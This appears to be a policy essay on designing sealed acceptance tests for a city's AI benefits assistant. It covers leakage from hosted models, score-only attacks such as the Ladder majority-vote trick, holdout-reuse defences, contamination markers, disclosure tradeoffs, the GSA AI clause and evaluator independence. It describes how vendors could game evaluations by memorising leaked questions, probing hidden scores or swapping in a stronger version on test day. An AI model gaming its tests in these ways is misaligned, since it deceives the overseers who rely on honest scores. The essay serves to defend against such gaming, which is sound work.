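Under the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (M-25-22, 2025), the data US federal agencies use for an independent evaluation "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should match as closely as possible what the system will handle in use.

The two conditions in M-25-22 can conflict. The most realistic questions are those residents have already typed to the assistant, but a vendor that hosts the assistant has them too. For the acceptance test, the city can avoid this conflict by using questions from its phone line and inbox. M-25-22 also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor in some cases, if they monitor it closely. That exception drops the first condition, so testing done under it is a poor basis for deciding payment.

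To check all its limits, the city needs about 3,700 questions. These should yield 1,570 answers for the overall limits and about 1,870 more for the six groups, with a margin for questions that the assistant declines. The city also needs a reserve of the same size, in case of a retest or a leak, and perhaps 500 practice questions to give to bidders. Staff draw all the questions at random from the past year's enquiries, one per enquiry, with extra draws for the groups. They replace names and case numbers but don't correct spelling mistakes or fill in missing facts. They then assign the questions at random to the test, reserve and practice sets.

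Some questions will be nearly the same in every set. If thousands of residents ask when payments arrive, the question belongs in both the practice set and the sealed one, because an assistant that has practised it will also get it right in use. Two enquiries from the same resident about an unusual problem should go in the same set, or the practice question will reveal the answer to the sealed one.

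Before any bidder's system runs, two advisers agree on the grading rules and separately write an answer to each sealed question, noting the rule it relies on. If they saw the assistant's replies first, a fluent mistake might sway them. They should not use a public chatbot to draft the answers, since that would send the sealed questions to an AI company, possibly one of the bidders. The reserve questions don't need answers until the city uses them, and some rules may have changed by then.

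The city then calculates a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. The city sends the string to every bidder before the first run. If a losing bidder later suspects that the city changed the answers, a neutral person can recalculate the hash and compare it with the string the bidders received. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise a bidder who obtained the questions could use the hash to confirm that they were genuine.

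A hash protects bidders from the city, but it doesn't keep the questions secret. The city therefore limits access to a few people who have no dealings with bidders, and logs who opens the file, when and why. The log gives an investigator a short list of people to ask, though it can't prove that nobody copied a question.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, used a similar three-way split for 1,670 legal questions based on Thai court decisions. Their sealed test has 500 questions, 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. They drew a public practice set of 498 the same way, leaving out any question that overlapped with the sealed test. The other 672 are a reserve that will replace the sealed test if it leaks.

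Across 13 models, scores on the practice set and the held-out set differed by 0.05 points on average, and by at most 0.16, on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the two sets are equally hard, so a new model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it.

This alarm detects only leaks from the practice set. If the sealed questions leak, the sealed score rises too, and if both sets leak equally, the scores show no gap. Both sets come from published court decisions, with the reference answers copied from the rulings, so a model may have read the ruling behind a sealed question. Residents' private enquiries don't have this weakness, but the city's alarm would be much less sensitive. With 500 practice answers and 1,570 sealed ones, two failure rates of 2% can differ by about 1.4 points through chance alone.

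### When the vendor hosts the model

Most vendors run their language models on their own servers or a cloud company's. The city has to send its test questions there, so the vendor can read and copy them.

Researchers also have to send their private questions to a provider when they test a model on its servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 school mathematics problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, and had to send it to AI companies to test their models. They believed that the companies typically didn't train on such data, but held back a few finished problems in case this was wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues never publish their sealed questions, but 13 of the models on their leaderboard are available only through their providers' servers. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also marked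 the answers, so those companies' servers presumably handled the reference answers as well.

A buyer has four main ways to limit the exposure:

| Arrangement | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No-retention terms | The vendor agrees to delete the questions and not train on them | The buyer can't easily verify the deletion |
| Single-use questions | A copied question is of little use because the buyer never asks it again | Staff at the vendor can read the questions during the test |
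| Buyer-controlled environment | The buyer runs the system on its own machines, cut off from the internet | Many vendors won't hand over a model, and the copy may differ from the hosted service |
| Secure enclave | A protected part of the processor handles the model and questions, and each side can check which program runs there | The hardware or program may have flaws, and few buyers have the staff to check |

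ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles most people can solve, requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It still expects limited leakage over time, so it calls the set of puzzles it sends them "semi-private". It also turns off web search, because a model that searches for help can put the question on the web. The city's assistant should likewise search only the city's own documents during the test.

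M-25-22, a memo from the Executive Office of the President, suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own networks. It also requires contracts to bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without consent. A vendor might argue that an assistant built for one city is neither, so the city's contract should also forbid the vendor from using the test questions to tune it.

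Single-use questions with no-retention terms are probably the best choice for the city, since they need no special equipment. The city should send all the questions in one short run, so that the vendor doesn't have time to study the early ones and correct the assistant before similar ones arrive.

### How scores leak a test that nobody has seen

A test can leak even if its questions stay secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only the scores. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits 400 answer sheets filled in at random, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each question. The combined sheet will score about 64% on the hidden test but only 50% on new questions, because each score revealed a little about the hidden answers and the vote combined that information. *Exploiting an Oracle that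 Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that scores can even reveal the answers to individual items.

A vendor can't answer benefits questions by guessing at random, but it can learn about the hidden test from its scores. For example, it can change only its housing answers and see whether the number of failures falls. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this risk for the first ARC benchmark, whose organisers used the same 100 private tasks in four contests and gave out roughly 10,000 scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this kind of score reporting a slow information leak.

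Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, a way to answer many queries about one hidden set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a budget B and an amount of random noise.
2. When a developer submits a system, the program scores it on both the practice set and the hidden set.
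3. If the scores differ by less than T, give or take some noise, the developer receives the practice score, which it could have calculated itself.
4. If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden score with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The developer thus learns very little about the hidden set unless it has overfitted to the practice set. For m queries, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the number of hidden cases n is at least of the order of

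[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of queries enters only through its logarithm, so a developer can make many queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The proof assumes that the hidden cases are independent random draws from the population of interest, that each case scores between 0 and 1, and that the developer learns about the cases only through the program.

In an experiment with random labels, where no method could truly beat 50% accuracy, reusing an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 cases produced a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this, but with a threshold of 0.04 its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, twice the city's error limit. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in this experiment than their proof requires. With the proof's constants, it would take about 100 million cases to guarantee an error of at most one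 point over ten queries, with 95% confidence and a budget of one.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, suits a contest where only the best result so far matters:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η and starts with no best score.
2. When a developer submits a system, the program calculates its error rate on the hidden set.
3. If that rate beats the developer's best by more than η, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
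4. Otherwise the program repeats the old best.

The developer therefore never sees small lucky gains. With a suitable step size, the published best after k submissions is very likely to be within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. On an ordinary scoreboard the error can grow as √(k/n), and no method can guarantee better than the order of √(log(k)/n). Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically by checking whether an improvement exceeds its standard error.

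The Ladder also assumes a random hidden sample, and its simplest form assumes one account per developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts, which matters if a vendor can bid through several subsidiaries. The constants are a problem here too, since the bound requires several million cases for ten submissions and a total error of two points.

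These guarantees cover the worst case, and most developers aren't attackers. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scoreboard, because little overfitting had occurred. But a regulator with a large bank of questions and many vendors could still reasonably use either method.

More simply, the city can report only "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues analyse a similar scheme that gives yes-or-no answers from a fixed budget. A vendor that hears only "fail" until it passes could have planned all its versions in advance, so none of them depends on the sealed questions. The buyer's risk is then at most the number of attempts times 5%, even if every attempt uses the same questions.

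This works only if the vendor never sees the questions. The city's vendor may host the model, which would let it see them, and it must see the failed answers to exercise its right to contest marks. Any retest therefore has to use questions from the reserve.

### Finding out whether a test has leaked

Whole benchmarks were found in training data in 2026, so a buyer may want to check for leaks as well as prevent them. One way is to write a fresh replica of the test and compare scores on the two versions. An early example is GSM1k, a replica of the public mathematics set GSM8K. Its writers used no AI and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, and participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, although the leading models of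 2024 showed little or no drop.

If the replica is equally hard, a drop shows that the old score overstated the model's ability, but not whether the developer trained on the test questions or on thousands of similar ones. Detecting a drop also takes many questions when failure rates are low. If the city's assistant failed 1% of 1,570 old questions and 2% of 1,570 fresh ones, the difference would be only a little over two standard errors, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

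Rewording the old questions takes less work, but it misses most of the effect of leaked questions. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, relative to problems that had not leaked. Comparing originals with paraphrases would detect only the six-point difference. They estimate that such a check misses 76% of the effect, with an interval of 50% to 113%.

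Paraphrases can also raise false alarms. Opoku and Banahene cite a benchmark on which models with no known exposure scored about 21 points lower after rewording alone. They propose applying the same rewording to questions that were never public and measuring how far scores fall.

The city would learn more by changing the facts in a test case. If it raises the resident's income to just above the limit, the correct answer changes from yes to no, and an assistant that repeats the old answer shows that it has memorised it. An assistant that applies the rules correctly to the new facts may still have seen the original case.

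Planted markers give more direct evidence that a model has trained on the test. The public NitiBench+ files each contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. If a model can write out the string unprompted, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. But a developer can delete the string with a simple search, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on the questions.

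The DyePack method uses randomised markers, which are harder to explain away. The city could add ten unscored questions about invented leaflets to the sealed file, and pick each "correct" answer at random from ten options. An assistant that had never seen the file would match five or more of these answers only about once in 600 tests. If each person with access had a copy with different answers, the matches would also point to the copy that leaked. They would not show who passed it on or whether the vendor's managers knew. A vendor that spotted the odd questions could also remove them.

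### Tests that have stayed sealed for years

In its 2006 face recognition test, NIST used images that developers had not seen, and it still runs sealed tests of this kind. Developers submit a finished program, which NIST runs unchanged, and the program is not allowed to adapt to the test images. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, developers first run their software through a public validation package, so they can fix technical faults without using up an attempt. A NIST evaluation is expected or required for many contracts, so developers have a strong reason to game it.

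NIST originally ran its facial recognition tests every two to four years. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that developers wanted more frequent tests, and that from 2017 they could submit at any time. In its main tracks, NIST now accepts one submission from each participant every four months, which limits how much a developer can learn from its scores.

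A larger test helps too. A 2019 NIST report covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Even a thousand scores would be only one per 18,000 images, while the first ARC contests gave out about 100 scores per task. The city can copy the limit on submissions, but it can't match the size of the test. It also has a harder job keeping its answers correct, because they can change when the council amends a rule, while the identity of the person in a photograph stays the same.

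ARC Prize now protects its benchmark by splitting it into separate sets and releasing a new version roughly once a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones, with only total scores published for the hidden sets. Commercial models are never exposed to the fully private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage".

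ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, but for the opposite reason to NitiBench+. Developers can already tune to the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap is easier to interpret when the sets are equally hard. When ARC Prize checks outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where difficulty is well matched, but up to 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Either tolerance would be far too wide for a 2% limit.

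### What a sealed test costs

A sealed test can go out of date without anyone noticing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues based an earlier benchmark on the Thai statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the law. If 2.3% of the city's reference answers were wrong, a perfect assistant would appear to fail about 36 of 1,570 questions, more than the acceptance number of 22. Staff can use the note of which rule each answer relies on to find the affected questions whenever a rule changes. They should correct those answers before the next run and send bidders a new hash.

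Mistakes also last longer when outsiders can't see the questions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the private tasks of the first benchmark had not changed since 2019 despite known flaws. No single entry in the 2020 contest solved more than 20% of them, but simple search programs from different teams together solved 49%, so nearly half the tasks were poor measures of the reasoning they were supposed to test. Having a second person answer every question independently catches some errors early. Zhang and colleagues drafted 2,108 problems for GSM1k, and only 1,419 remained after that stage. Publishing questions once they are no longer in use lets outsiders find the rest, and Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing theirs by June 2025.

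Renewing the test costs the most. If two advisers each spend ten minutes writing an answer to each of 3,700 questions, they need about 1,230 hours, or about $62,000 at $50 an hour, before anyone marks the assistant's replies. Running the model costs much less. In the NitiBench+ tests, the most expensive model cost $1.74 per question, which would be about $870 for the whole sealed set. Tests that need human volunteers cost even more. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment solved.

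Cities that apply the same state rules could share a sealed test and split the cost. Each city would need to keep the test secret, since a leak from one would spoil it for all. Each would also still have to write its own questions about local benefits.

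## Deciding how much of the test to disclose

The city has sealed its questions, but it still has to decide what else to tell bidders about the test. Most information about a test helps honest vendors prepare and dishonest ones cheat. The balance differs greatly between, say, a list of topics and an answer key, so the city should decide item by item.

| Item | Who gains if the city publishes it | What a vendor could do with it | Sensible choice |
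|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement | Bidders can price the work, and residents know what to expect | Aim for the limit and no better | Publish |
| The topics | Bidders learn where to spend their effort | Neglect whatever is not on the list | Publish if the list covers the whole requirement |
| The scoring method | Bidders can mark their own answers, and outsiders can spot bad rules | Tune answers to the quirks of a grading program | Publish the rules but withhold any program |
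| Sample cases | Bidders new to benefits work see what residents ask | Tune to the style of the samples | Publish a few hundred |
| The actual cases | A vendor that failed can check its marks | Memorise the answers | Withhold until after use |
| The date | The vendor can avoid maintenance work that day | Put a stronger version in place for the day | Announce the acceptance test but not later checks |
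| The results | Residents, losing bidders and other cities | Work out hidden answers from repeated scores | Publish once the city has made its decision |

Bidders should see the rules that the advisers follow, including the borderline examples, because vendors need to know what counts as a failure in order to prevent it. Any grading program should be withheld, since a vendor with a copy can run it thousands of times overnight and keep whatever wording scores best.

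### When to announce the topics

The economist Edward Lazear compared exams with speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If there are few police and their locations are secret, drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the locations at least slows traffic on those roads. If there are many police or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey the limit everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose it must cover ten topics, and it costs the vendor $20,000 per topic to make its answers reliable. The city can test only some of the topics, and the vendor loses $60,000 for each tested topic it has neglected. If the city announces which topics it will test, the vendor fixes only those. If the city chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, the vendor compares the $20,000 cost of fixing a topic with the expected loss from neglecting it.

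| Topics tested | Expected loss per neglected topic under secrecy | Topics fixed under secrecy | Topics fixed if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $18,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | $24,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | $48,000 | 10 | 8 |

Secrecy works better than disclosure once the share of topics tested exceeds the ratio of the cost of fixing a topic to the loss, which here is one third. If fixing each topic cost the vendor $50,000, secrecy would achieve nothing until the city tested nine of the ten. Lazear similarly concludes that pupils who find learning difficult do better when they know what will be on the exam.

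The calculation assumes that the vendor knows the odds, minimises its expected costs and can improve one topic at a time. It also assumes that preparing for an announced topic really improves the answers, just as drivers slow down near a known patrol. This last assumption is reasonable for topics but not for individual questions, because a vendor can memorise the answers to those. Lazear's case for announcements therefore gives the city no reason to reveal its sealed questions.

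The city samples at random from everything residents ask, so it tests nearly every sizeable topic. Suppose the assistant gets every answer wrong on a topic that makes up 1% of questions, and 1% of answers wrong on everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 2%, so it fails the 1,570-answer test 95% of the time. Publishing the full list of topics therefore does little harm, since a vendor can't safely neglect any of the larger ones.

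But if the neglected topic is rare, making up one question in a thousand, the assistant still passes about nine times in ten. If such a topic matters, as payments to bereaved parents might, the city should announce a separate test with extra questions on it.

### Hidden weights and tougher pass marks

A buyer can also disclose everything the test might score but hide how much weight each part will get. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) analyses this using a model in which a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier.

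Suppose the vendor has 100 weeks to divide between housing answers and disability answers. A week on disability produces one unit of improvement, and a week on housing produces 1.1. If the city pays $500 per unit in either topic, the vendor earns $55,000 by working only on housing and $52,500 by splitting its time equally, so it ignores disability.

Now the city pays $1,000 per unit for only one topic, which it picks at random after the work is done. A vendor that works only on housing has an even chance of earning $110,000 or nothing. One that splits its time earns either $55,000 or $50,000. A vendor that cares only about average pay still chooses housing, but a cautious one splits its time.

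Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that opaque schemes are more likely to beat transparent ones when the worker strongly dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task, and when the buyer needs both tasks done. Small or closely correlated errors in measuring performance also favour opacity. But opacity exposes the worker to more risk for the same total effort, and a cautious vendor will charge for that. A large AI company with hundreds of contracts might barely react to uncertainty about one bonus, so the city could end up burdening its smallest bidders with a safeguard that has little effect on the largest. The city can get balanced work more cheaply through the separate limits for each group of residents, which a vendor has to meet whatever the weights.

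Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta, in *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), study a test that the party being tested can falsify at a cost. The best test they find sets a tougher standard than the buyer needs. Suppose the buyer needs an error rate of 2% or less, passing is worth $100,000 to the vendor, and faking each one-point drop in the measured rate costs $80,000. Leaving sampling error aside, a pass mark of 2% lets in vendors with true rates of up to 3.25%, because faking 1.25 points costs exactly $100,000. A pass mark of 0.75% would keep out every vendor above 2%.

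Vendors with true rates between 0.75% and 2% would then have to fake their scores too, although their systems are good enough. Perez-Richet and Skreta accept this, and their best test also gives some vendors of substandard systems a chance of approval, to reduce their incentive to falsify. A city would struggle to defend either feature to a losing bidder. The result also depends on the buyer knowing what falsification costs and committing to its rule in advance.

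The model does give a good reason to keep the test cases secret, however. If secrecy raises the cost of faking to $200,000 a point, the city can relax its pass mark from 0.75% to 1.5% and still keep out the same vendors. Honest vendors then have an easier standard to meet, so secrecy is partly in their interest.

None of these models supports hiding the standard itself. Drivers know the speed limit in Lazear's model, the worker knows both tasks in Ederer, Holden and Meyer's, and the vendor knows the test in Perez-Richet and Skreta's. The US government came close to hiding its standard in 2026.

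### The GSA's right to run its own benchmarks

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, published the first draft of its AI contract clause in March 2026. According to *GSA's New AI Clause*, a guide by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft allowed the government to assess AI systems at any time on undisclosed benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

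The June draft narrowed the clause in many ways but still let the government run unannounced automated assessments. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the government had to reveal its benchmarks and methods only when it cited biased AI as the basis for an adverse action. The draft also required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the unbiased AI principles, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts.

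GSA issued the final clause in September as a deviation from its regulations, which allowed it to take effect on 19 October, before formal rulemaking. The clause gives the government the right to "conduct automated assessments" of the same four subjects and of "other factors determined by the Government" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Paragraph (j) covers the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide tools for testing it (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service (Wiley, a law firm, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*), so a vendor presumably can't block the tests with its own ban on benchmarking.

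Neither Will nor Zava mentions the June terms on withholding benchmarks and methods, or the exception that forced the government to reveal them, so we can't tell from their accounts whether either survived. The withholding terms may matter less than they seem to, because a government with no duty to publish its benchmarks can keep them private anyway. The exception matters more, because without it a contractor might have to start a formal dispute to see the evidence against its system. Vendors should check paragraph (j) for the exception before signing.

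Other changes limit the consequences of a failed secret test. The final clause asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. False answers on a benchmark don't show that the contractor made too little effort, so a bad score is weaker grounds for termination than it was under the June draft. But Will reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time", while the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with the performance issues.

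Disclosure is also mostly one-way. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'*, an account of reactions to the final clause, that contractors must still hand over, on request, testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles.

### Vendors' objections

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, objected that the June draft would leave its members unable to tell whether their models were performing as expected. It acknowledged that publishing specific tests could lead companies to build models that pass only those tests. It therefore asked for a "high-level and immutable description" of the benchmarks when the parties sign the contract.

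That request is modest, and the economics supports most of it. A vendor can know the requirement without knowing the test cases. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public should be able to understand the requirements. "Unsolicited ideological content" does not meet that standard, since two honest readers could easily disagree about which answers contain it. Every limit, including the city's 2%, invites vendors to stop just inside it, so a GSA official could not reject a precise definition on that ground alone.

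The word "immutable" is too strong. A description fixed for the life of a contract would soon omit new benefits, new languages and new ways to cheat. The buyer should be able to change it with notice, but only for future tests.

Vendors also worry that a secret test may be wrong, and public benchmarks give them good reason to. OpenAI found serious faults in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed, even though that benchmark had been public for more than a year. Faults in a secret test could last longer. If faulty reference answers fail 0.5% of the city assistant's good answers, a true error rate of 1% is measured as 1.5%, and the assistant's chance of passing falls from 95% to 43%.

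Under the June draft, the government would disclose the evidence when it acted on it. The Association for Competitive Technology read this as applying only to termination, by which time the contractor would have spent money trying to fix a fault it couldn't see. The rule could also have discouraged the government from terminating a bad contract, because an agency that used one benchmark for twenty contractors would have had to expose the benchmark to terminate one of them.

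The objection about arbitrariness concerns who controls the method. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that the method could change with a new administration, or because an official disliked how a company had negotiated, and pointed to Anthropic's legal dispute with the Department of War. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Will that the final clause still leaves officials a little room to pressure vendors, though less than the drafts did.

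The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But it set no minimum time for the fix. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, suggested 30 or 60 days. It also objected that the draft left blank the limit on the contractor's share of decommissioning costs. The final clause sets that limit at 25% of the affected order, according to Will.

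The limit makes the risk easier to price. On a $2 million order, the contractor's liability for decommissioning is at most $500,000. A vendor that estimates a 5% chance of paying that amount because of a faulty test would add about $25,000 to its bid. The Association for Competitive Technology predicted higher prices and fewer small bidders but gave no figures. Ederer, Holden and Meyer's result on risk suggests that the predicted direction is correct.

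Many contractors build on a model that another company controls. Will reported that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI system does. The Coalition wanted to limit liability for decommissioning to failures that the contractor causes. This is a fair argument about who should pay, but a weak one against testing, because residents receive the whole system and the contractor chose the model inside it. If nobody in the supply chain will accept responsibility for wrong answers, the buyer needs to know that before it signs.

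### Publishing the method and keeping the cases secret

The city can meet most of these objections without weakening its test. It should publish the requirement, the grading rules, how it samples questions, and the 500 practice questions with marked answers. Bidders can then grade their own systems as the advisers would. The hash protects bidders from later changes to the test, and drawing the questions at random from residents' enquiries stops officials from picking questions that a vendor they dislike would fail.

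After the final decision, the city should release the questions, the assistant's answers and the marks. If the vendor hosts the model, its servers have already received the questions, so continued secrecy would mostly keep them from rival bidders and give the current vendor an advantage if the city reused any in the next tender. The city should hold back enquiries that describe circumstances so unusual that a neighbour could recognise the resident even without a name.

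A regulator that tests many vendors can't afford to release the whole test after every round. It could retire a fifth of its questions each round and publish only those. For a set the size of the city's, at the same rates of pay, reference answers for the replacements would cost about $12,000 a round, compared with about $62,000 for a whole new set.

Disputes are harder to settle when questions are reused, because showing a vendor the question it failed lets it prepare for the next test. A neutral reviewer can help by examining the question, the vendor's answer and the reference answer. The vendor learns only the type of error and the rule involved, for example "applied the wrong income limit, housing support". This puts the vendor at a disadvantage, because it has to argue its case without seeing the evidence, so both sides should choose the reviewer before the test. The city uses its questions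 only once, so it can show the vendor every failed answer and leave disputes to the benefits lawyer.

Federal agencies could do something similar by disclosing the failed cases with the written notice, before the correction period begins. The contractor could then fix the system or contest the marks while doing so could still change the outcome. The agency would need fresh cases for the recheck, because the contractor could otherwise correct only the answers it had seen.

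The right to contest individual marks creates little work near the pass mark. If the advisers fail 30 answers and the lawyer spends an hour on each, the review takes 30 hours. But vendors contest only failures, so every correction raises their score. Having the lawyer recheck 30 random passes would hardly help, because so few passes are wrong that the sample would usually contain none. Instead, when a challenge shows that a reference answer relied on the wrong rule, the advisers should re-mark every answer that depends on that rule. If the reference answers used last year's income limit, for instance, the vendor might gain three answers that gave the new limit and lose two that had passed by repeating the old one.

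## Choosing, paying and protecting the evaluator

Once the city has sealed questions, limits and disclosure rules, it still needs someone to run the test. That person or firm will mark thousands of answers, many of them borderline, and slight leniency can change the result. For example, an assistant that gets 2% of residents' questions wrong will give about 31 wrong answers in a test of 1,570, and it will pass if the evaluator overlooks nine of them.

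### Four ways to arrange a test

The city could rely on the vendor's own test, run the test itself, accept a report from a firm the vendor hired, or have someone unconnected with the vendor choose and pay the evaluator.

| Who tests | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor reports its best run and leaves out the rest |
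| The buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The vendor, unless the buyer runs the system itself | The buyer, if the vendor's terms allow it | Officials who chose the system mark it kindly |
| A third party that the vendor hires | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Often the evaluator, but only with the vendor's consent | The vendor hires a lenient evaluator or buries a bad report |
| A third party that someone else assigns and pays | A regulator, a fund or the buyer | The same body, sometimes from fees on vendors | The vendor, unless a law or contract compels it | The evaluator or the body that assigned it | The vendor withholds evidence, or the evaluator takes the fee and skimps on the work |

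Vendors know their systems best, and the scores they publish are mostly accurate, so the vendor's own test may be enough for a low-risk tool. A buyer that does the testing avoids the vendor's conflict of interest but may still depend on the vendor for evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to get data out of its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply complete and credible figures on time, which hampered later audits.

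A third-party evaluator doesn't help much if the vendor hires it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling securities paid agencies to rate them, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors trusted the ratings and bought securities backed by risky mortgages as if they were safe. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value.

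A vendor can benefit from shopping around for an evaluator even if every evaluator is honest, because it can privately commission several tests and show the city only the one that its assistant passed by luck. Evaluators also differ in strictness, so the vendor gains even more from choosing its own.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should pick and pay the evaluator comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed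 this arrangement for about half the plants studied.

The old system had many safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

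The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
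- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

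Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked unremarkable. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.3 standard deviations lower than the colleges measured.

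Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

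By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues also found an improvement in reporting when they compared each auditor's work under the two systems. The improvement therefore came from the new system itself, not from its attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay the auditor more than the fund does. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still help an auditor win business, despite the re-checks. And assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

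### How far it carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that a vendor hires has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors had, so similar reforms would probably help. The effect might be smaller if AI evaluators are already more diligent than those auditors, many of whom apparently skipped measurements altogether.

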